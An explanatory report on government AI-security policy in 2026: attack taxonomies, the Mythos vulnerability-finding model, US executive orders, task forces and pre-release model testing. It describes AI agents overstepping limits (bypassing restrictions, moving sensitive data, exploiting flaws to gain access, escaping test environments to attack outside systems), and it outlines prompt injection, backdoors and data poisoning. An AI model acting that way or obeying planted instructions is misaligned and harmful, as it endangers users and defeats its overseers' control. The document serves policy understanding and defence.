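# How governments and defence agencies secure AI: national frameworks and standards made with industry

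## What AI security means and how it became a matter of national security

AI security is the protection of AI systems, their training data and their model weights against attack, theft and tampering. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Researchers were attacking machine-learning systems and publishing ways to defend them long before governments took much interest. Since 2023, and much faster since the spring of 2026, governments have treated AI security as a matter of national security and broadened the term. When American or British officials speak of AI security today, they may be worried about a hospital chatbot that leaks patient records, or about a frontier model that could help someone break into the hospital's computer systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most advanced capability of its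 time.

Governments secure AI by testing models before release, restricting who may use them, writing security terms into defence contracts and publishing standards, most of which are voluntary.

### Three problems under one name

Officials often run together three problems that need different defences.

In an attack on an AI system, somebody corrupts its training data, tricks it with a doctored input or steals it. In an attack carried out with AI, somebody uses a model to break into another party's network, and the model may well be working exactly as its developer built it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks, published guidance on attacks of the second kind in December 2026. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency wants defenders to more quickly shut down intrusions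 by AI agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision.

The remaining problem can arise without an attacker. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, calls it a "control incident" when an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. Its examples are an agent that bypasses restrictions to reach systems it has no permission to use, one that moves sensitive data somewhere it should not go, and one that finds and exploits a security flaw to give itself access.

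Confusing these categories leads to bad policy. Strong protection for a model's weights stops a thief from running the model, but it does nothing about a paying customer who asks the model for a working exploit or an agent that escapes its test environment. The categories also overlap. A thief can use a stolen model to attack others. And when an agent emails confidential files to an outside address, the logs look the same whether an attacker planted the instruction or the agent acted on its own, so an investigator may not know at first which kind of problem it is.

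### How people attack AI systems

The main American reference on attacks against AI systems themselves is a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goals come from ordinary computer security: making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results, or extracting private information. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker wants to get past the developer's safeguards.

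In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of a model's training examples. Spam filters were an early target, and research from 2008 showed that a filter sent enough junk mail full of ordinary words learns to block ordinary mail. A more serious variant is the backdoor, in which the attacker teaches the model to react to a hidden pattern. The model behaves normally until that pattern appears in its input.

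Evasion attacks happen once the model is in use. The attacker changes the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues cite well-known demonstrations in which altered images led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the oncoming lane.

Prompt injection is the characteristic attack on language models. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. A user can type such text directly to defeat the safeguards, but the indirect version worries security people more because the attacker never has to use the system. For example, an assistant that sorts its owner's e-mail might receive a message containing an instruction, in white type, to forward every password-reset message to a new address. If the assistant follows it, the attacker can take over the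 owner's accounts. The attack works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text. The danger grows as companies give models access to private databases and the power to run commands.

An attacker can steal a model in two ways. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers model extraction, in which the attacker sends a large number of queries and works out information about the model from the answers. The attacker can also break into the server and copy the file, for example with an engineer's stolen password. They leave break-ins to traditional cybersecurity, which is reasonable for a technical document, but it means the taxonomy is not a complete account of AI security, because it omits the method that gives an attacker the whole model at once.

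Finally, the attack can come from a supplier. Most organisations start from a model that somebody else has trained. If a clinic downloads a free model to read X-rays, it also installs any malicious code or backdoor that the publisher has hidden in it.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning methods in common use. Some theoretical results also limit how well popular defences can ever work. Engineers adopt a defence because it seems to hold up in practice, and a new attack may defeat it. A government that writes AI security into a standard or a contract clause can therefore require sensible precautions, but not a guarantee of security.

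The taxonomy is voluntary, like nearly everything NIST publishes. It also excludes failures that involve no adversary, which puts control incidents outside it.

### From safety to security, 2023 to 2025

The US government first framed its AI policy as a matter of safety. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order was long, but little of it bound private companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress paper critical of later policy, identifies two main categories of regulation in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud companies. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their safety tests to the government, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

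A year later, Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI security. It made the US AI Safety Institute, then a new office inside NIST, the main contact for developers willing to let the government test their models. It assigned classified testing of models' offensive cyber abilities to the NSA and made intelligence on foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority.

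President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says he "eliminated the Biden Administration's overreaching and harmful AI policies". In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The title page of the NIST taxonomy, from March 2025, lists one author from the "U.K. AI Security Institute" and another from the "U.S. AI Safety Institute". By June the American institute had also dropped "Safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

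In July 2025, the US AI Action Plan set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Most of the plan was about removing regulation and building faster, but it also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks.

AI security policy, in the narrow sense, seems to have largely survived the change of administration. The new administration dropped the reporting duties and the wider concerns about fairness and rights. It kept, more or less intact, the plan for a small office in NIST to test models by agreement with their developers, with classified work done elsewhere, though the plan lacked urgency until 2026.

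### The Mythos announcement

The issue became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and software maintainers so that they could start fixing them.

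An attack needs both a flaw and an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to do something, and Claude Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, they ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five, where five means the attacker fully controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten separate, fully patched programs.

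One of the bugs had sat for 27 years in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but never checked the start. It also compared positions by subtraction, so a start value about two billion away from the real one made the subtraction overflow and give the wrong sign. The system then treated the same number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way. The search that found the bug took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

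The model's findings had limits. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would have been hard to turn into an attack. The model also found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. Outsiders had only a small sample to judge by in April, because Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws, which had not yet been fixed. Hired experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and their severity rating exactly matched the model's in 89% of them.

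Hackers have always found bugs, but this alarmed officials partly because exploiting them no longer required expert skill. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked the model for a way into a system before going home and had a complete working exploit in the morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a later paper by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and join them into a complete attack.

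Repairs depend on human maintainers, and the flaws were piling up faster than people could check them, let alone fix them. Anyone else who got a comparable model would find most of the same flaws still unfixed. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the same day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies.

Perhaps the most awkward fact for a government was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, there is no separate hacking programme for a regulator to ban, because any developer that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at both breaking into systems and repairing them.

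Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They cite the fuzzer, a tool that feeds random input to a program until it breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today they mainly help defenders find bugs first. The researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Much of the policy that followed reflects disagreement over how long that short term will last, which the history of fuzzers cannot resolve because they are much less capable than these models.

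Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the offensive and defensive abilities of its Mythos model with US officials. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which cites "new national security considerations" that call for coordinated action across agencies. The Center for American Progress says that Mythos triggered the order, and the timing is consistent with that.

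### What the GAO found about attack and defence

Mythos showed what a model could do when its developer used it. The best official survey of what attackers were doing with AI is *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for the US Congress. GAO read the literature, interviewed agencies, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. The report concludes that AI magnifies familiar kinds of attack by making phishing messages and deepfakes more convincing, and by making attacks faster, larger and more precise. The newer trend is the use of agents that carry out several stages of an attack with very little human input.

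The office gives two examples, both from industry reporting. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker got in with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, on devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June 2026 investigators uncovered an operation that used AI agents to read security research for new attack techniques, try malicious code against different security products in a test environment, and report which versions escaped detection.

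As the GAO describes them, neither case depended on a previously unknown flaw of the kind that Mythos finds. A second login step would probably have stopped the February campaign. This suggests that much of the damage in 2026 still came through weaknesses that defenders knew how to fix, though it is no reason to dismiss Mythos.

Defenders have used AI for decades, for instance to analyse network traffic. Generative models now also help them find flaws in source code and quickly review large amounts of network data. The experts the GAO consulted listed several obstacles: cost, a shortage of skills, poor data sharing, fragmented regulation, and the fact that a generative tool gives attackers another target. They also noted that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good a generative model is at attack or defence.

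This last gap weakens some of the GAO's own policy options. The office lists 16, without recommending any of them. They include human approval for consequential actions by AI security tools, a rule-based fallback for when the AI fails, and a restriction on autonomous AI in consequential functions "pending certification". Someone would have to write the criteria before any system could be certified.

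### The agencies, and why some of them now say "Super Intelligence"

A handful of bodies do most of the work:

- NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, guidelines and standards.
- CAISI, inside NIST, is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It evaluates American and foreign models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, without classified material and under voluntary agreements.
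- The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its AI Security Center works on securing AI.
- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, also helps the companies that run power, water and other critical infrastructure.
- The Department of War, the name that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, buys AI for the armed forces and sets the terms on which it buys.
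- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president.
- In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the National Cyber Security Centre gives technical advice on defending systems.
- The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Two of the American names changed in the autumn of 2026 for reasons unrelated to security. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" from then on, and a week later he signed an executive order to that effect. According to Hendrix, the order commits the executive branch to the new term and its abbreviation, SI, and adds that it "will not acknowledge" the old one.

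*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and applies it to SI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so even a simple program that ranks job applications is now officially Super Intelligence. Developers use "superintelligence", usually written as one word, to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. Readers should therefore take an "SI control incident" in an NSA document to mean that an ordinary AI agent went beyond its instructions, not that a machine has surpassed human intelligence.

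CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST. The NSA's centre has become the Super Intelligence Security Center. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads a new Super Intelligence Task Force.

The old and new terms will both be in use for some time. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and it does not apply to the text of statutes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department page in December, and half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promises that Congress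 will do the same from 2027, except when referring to models close to superintelligence in the older sense.

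## How the White House assigns the work to agencies

The president gives agencies their AI security work mainly by signing directives addressed to the officials who run them. The government publishes executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal. National security memorandums direct the armed forces and intelligence agencies in a similar way, and parts of them can stay secret. Both bind officials because the president is their superior. Neither can give the government new money or new powers over private companies, because only Congress can do that. A later president can cancel either with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order.

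Trump signed one of each in the first week of June 2026, and the two documents end with nearly the same legal clauses. Agencies must carry them out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with the money Congress provides, and nobody gains a right to enforce them in court. A hospital harmed by an agency's missed deadline, for example, cannot use either document to sue, so pressure on the agency has to come from the president or Congress.

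### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" of the AI industry. Its stated policy is to work with private companies on modernising and hardening computer systems, to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and to cultivate American AI capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

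The text that the White House issued sets these tasks:

| Due in 2026 | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems |
| 2 July | Secretary of War | Prioritise the cyber defence of the department's own systems |
| 2 July | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives and guidance for civilian agencies; expand services that use AI for defence; help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools |
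| 2 July | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with industry |
| 2 July | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| 1 August | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and a voluntary scheme for early government access |
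| No date | Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The cyber-defence work is divided according to who runs the computers. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body dating from 1990, is responsible for systems involved in intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order. The Department of War protects its own networks. CISA covers the civilian agencies, the only part of the government it can give orders to.

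Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. CISA has to release documents, so outsiders can see whether it has done so. The committee and the Secretary of War only have to take "appropriate and expeditious action", which might cover almost anything they were already doing. That wording gives Congress little basis for holding either of them to account, though there may be good reasons not to publish a list of improvements to military networks.

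CISA's duties extend furthest outside the government. Under the order, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These are models that the director of the NSA judges to have passed a classified threshold of hacking ability. A small hospital would still need staff who could use such a model and act on the results.

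The order provides no new money for this work. OMB has to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds to spare. The Department of War pays for publishing the order, which is the only cost the order assigns to a particular department.

### What CISA has done with the order

CISA moved first, in June, when its acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that binding directives would follow soon, including requirements on vulnerability management. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, he also promised to give agencies access to certain AI platforms before the end of that week.

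On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws in their software quickly and lets them put off the less dangerous ones. That is a sensible response to models that find flaws faster than people can repair them, since an agency that treats every flaw as urgent will probably reach the worst ones late. The new deadline is three days, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. CISA built on two older directives, one of which, from 2019, had allowed 15 days for critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet.

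The directive also shows how far a presidential instruction reaches. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) defines a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction" to departments and agencies of the executive branch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the directive does not apply to contractors, but that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run agency systems. Other organisations, such as banks and power companies, can choose whether to follow it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes Andersen as saying that the agency "strongly encourages all partners" to do something similar.

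The order's role in producing the directive is less clear. The directive fits what Andersen had promised, and CISA linked it to AI's effect on the number of known flaws and the time left to repair them. But eight days is very little time to write a rule for the whole civilian government, so CISA had probably been drafting it before Trump signed the order.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

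Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to what it calls the national security enterprise: the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national-security role. Its policy is grouped under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

For adoption and adaptation, agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", buy from several suppliers, and adapt commercial or open-source models before building their own. By 3 October they had to revise their purchasing rules so that soldiers and analysts would no longer work with weaker models than the public can use.

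Assurance covers supplier relations and testing. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a supplier to disable a model that runs on the supplier's own servers, but the supplier can still do it. The government would have to run its own copy to remove that ability.

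Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), written for government suppliers, highlights this provision and predicts that the four policy headings will become contract requirements. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct or say how often a company must offend, so officials have wide discretion and suppliers have little guidance for planning.

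The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for evaluating AI used in national security. Agencies had to draft a joint strategy and a baseline of security practices by the same date. The memorandum defines AI security narrowly, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. The order signed three days earlier focuses more on what a model could do to other people's systems.

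Under its accountability heading, the memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, or to build ideological bias into it. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The text does mostly repeat that agencies must obey existing law. Any new limits would be in the detailed policies that the memorandum orders others to write. These include a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and a governance policy for AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September.

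The memorandum also tells agencies to help guard frontier models and the data centres that run them. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes this as its second aim, alongside speed. The NSA's AI Security Center, the Departments of War and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The government might share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weak points, or improve the physical security of its buildings. One threat the memorandum names is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected from someone else's. Companies can decline the help without breaking any rule.

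Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies met these deadlines, partly because one of the products is a classified annex. White House officials also review the security baseline and the testing methods before publication, and the testing methods may never be published in full. Agencies also had to plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI, but only if Congress pays for them.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

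The memorandum cancels Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 and its accompanying guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. A companion framework to the 2024 memorandum had listed uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid and others that needed extra checks. Trump cancelled the old guidance at once and gave officials 90 days to write the new policy, so agencies may have had no common set of rules for up to three months, though existing laws and their own policies still applied.

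The choice of agencies changed too. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was to be the developers' main contact for testing. Trump's new memorandum mentions neither NIST nor CAISI, and the Secretary of Commerce is not among the 15 officials to whom it is addressed. The Commerce Department still has some role, because the order of 2 June has NIST consult on the testing of models. The NSA gained the most from the two directives. It makes the final decision on which models count as covered and has a leading role in protecting the companies that make them.

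Both administrations, however, gave classified cyber testing to the NSA and wanted intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign threats in AI. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, analyses the June order and the memorandum together. Its title stresses security, while the Small Wars Journal stresses speed. Both descriptions seem fair, because the government wants its own staff to have the newest models quickly, and that gives it more reason to worry that someone might steal or tamper with them.

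### The Super Intelligence Force

By the autumn the White House was worried instead about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Their developers had often taken weeks or months to disclose it. On 4 October, days after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry, critical infrastructure and civil society (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

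Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair. The other three are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law; Emil Michael, a vice chair and the defence undersecretary responsible for technology; and Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office in 2025. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

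The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out. It adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. That started a 120-day window, which by a simple count closes on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting the members agreed to commission a report on the risks of AI from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its three areas:

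- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses
- the control of models and accountability for what they do

The leaders also warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning still has some force because some of the leaders have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving customers, and Michael's department can stop buying from them. But both powers predate the task force, and neither was designed to make a laboratory report that its agent had escaped.

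So far the task force has held discussions and divided up some of the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord that AI executives signed in September, while Michael is building a system for laboratories to report incidents. At the latest known meeting, on 12 November, Michael described progress on reporting standards. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

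The task force has no statute behind it, which limits what it can do on the second subject. It can recommend legal protection for companies that share information about threats, but only Congress can renew the law they rely on, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects them when defensive monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. As of mid-November, it was due to expire in December.

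### The dispute over CISA's role

Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that public discussions of the group had left out CISA, the agency that already works with infrastructure operators, and that experts thought the task force could have trouble dealing with those operators as a result. In May, before the task force existed, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) found that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos. Andersen had joined early calls with companies, but the National Cyber Director's office led them. An industry source said that cuts and uncertainty had made it harder to know whom at CISA to tell about a threat.

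Andersen defended CISA on the administration's behalf in June, four months before the task force existed. He told the conference that CISA's name was "all over" the executive order, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He added that CISA would have "a foot in every single one" of the government's main areas of AI security work and would help the Treasury set up the vulnerability clearinghouse.

Andersen was right about the order, which names CISA in five provisions. The memorandum that Trump signed three days later does not name CISA, partly because it deals with military and intelligence systems, which are not CISA's job. But it also covers private data centres, which are closer to CISA's usual work. Andersen's answer does not settle the argument about the task force, because he gave it before the task force was announced. A task force of senior officials does not need to include every agency, and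 CISA could do its work under the order without being a member. The risk is that the task force will design a reporting scheme for hospitals and utilities without the people who know how those places handle an attack.

CISA may not be able to do much more if the White House asks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people have left the agency, including experts in AI security. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that CISA has lost a third of its staff and that the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that the official who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws announced in October that she was leaving too. At the time, AI was adding to the number of flaws to track. CISA can still write a rule quickly, as Directive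 26-04 shows, but helping thousands of small hospitals and utilities, which the order also calls for, takes far more people.

Geller (2026) also questioned the task force's own expertise in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, published the day after Trump announced it. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Kupor comes from venture capital and Michael from technology companies, so none of the four made a career in computer security. They can draw on the expertise of the science advisers, the NSA and Cairncross's office. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, supports the idea of the task force. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Nguyen argues that industry self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others.

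Staff at CAISSI, the renamed testing centre in the Commerce Department, were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This may give decision-makers more direct access to technical knowledge, but it also raises concerns about the centre's independence, since the White House has a political interest in how American models perform.

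CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. He has nominated Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive, who avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at a confirmation hearing in November, according to *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026).

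## Government testing of models before release

American developers can have government specialists test a new model before releasing it to the public. They can go through CAISI, the Commerce Department testing centre that now calls itself CAISSI, or through a newer scheme under Executive Order 14409, in which the NSA compares a model's hacking ability with a secret standard. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models under its own arrangements. Testers need the developer's consent unless the developer has made the weights publicly downloadable.

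### One model from notice to release

No federal law requires an American company to tell the government before it sells access, from its own servers, to a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A company that chooses to do so contacts CAISI, and can also ask whether the model counts as a covered frontier model under the order. Officials reportedly want to see a version close to launch (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), so testing comes late in the model's development.

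The company then gives the testers access, often to a version with weaker safeguards than customers will get, because a model that refuses to write an exploit would score badly even if it could write an excellent one. Safeguards consist of filters around the model, which block dangerous requests, and refusals that the model learned in training. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the hacking ability of several American models with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place, so the scores may understate what those models can do. CAISI separately tested publicly available versions with the filters on to see how much help an ordinary customer could get.

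The testers report their findings, and the company can strengthen a filter, delay the launch or do nothing. The company decides whether to release the model, since the order rules out compulsory licences. But companies have reason to cooperate, because in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

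### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements to let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their major new models before and after release. Within four months, the institute and its British counterpart had published the results of joint tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the models, so outsiders cannot tell how many frontier releases CAISI did not evaluate.

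CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which specialists from other agencies can take part in testing. A computer security expert may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, but a specialist from another agency could. The May agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably compare a model's answers with information they could not show a company's engineers.

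### The classified benchmark and the 30 days

Section 3 of the June order created the newer scheme. It required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests that scores each model's hacking ability, and to find the score at which a model should count as covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn its model's score.

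The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing toxins. CAISI could still test such a model for biological risks.

In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says that a developer can decline to take part in the program but cannot decline the designation. He reads the order correctly, although the NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model if the developer withheld it. After release, the NSA could test the product that everyone else uses.

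Under the White House order, developers who take part give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to give it to "other trusted partners", such as banks or utilities that need to repair their own systems. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the partners use the model before the public does, and the order does not specify for how long. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

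An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the shorter 30-day period "a game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. That is plausible if the government tests a finished model while the company prepares its launch, but the company would have little time to fix a serious problem found in the fourth week.

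The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that around 100 organisations had early access by August, under unpublished criteria. Early access is valuable because a company can repair its systems before its competitors know what the model can find.

### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August staff from those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms, went to Washington to go through it.

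The administration has not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national-security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies review the model while it stays in a high-security environment that logs every access, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it during the review. That would be a significant new limit, because companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, and earlier proposals for regulating AI mostly ignored internal use.

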